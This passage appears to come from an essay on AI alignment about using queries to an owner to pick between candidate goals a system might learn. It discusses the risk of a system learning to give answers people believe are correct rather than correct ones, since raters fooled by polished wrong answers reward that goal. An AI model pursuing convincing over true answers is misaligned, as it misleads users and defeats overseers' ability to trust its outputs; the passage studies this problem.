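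The owner can supply the missing information by answering a few queries. One answer from an owner who understands the query can be more useful than any number from the crowd, because the owner's intention defines the right label. If the owner wants accurate answers about the world from the system, though, knowing their own intention is not enough to choose the right label, since they may not know which answers are accurate.

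The difficulty is greatest when the two candidate goals are to give correct answers and to give answers that people believe are correct. These goals differ only when people are mistaken, for example about a polished but wrong answer. A contrastive query would show a rater such an answer, and a rater who believed it would pick the second goal. Other raters who can't check the answer any better would tend to make the same choice. A useful label has to come from someone who can find out the truth another way, such as by running the program or opening the vault.
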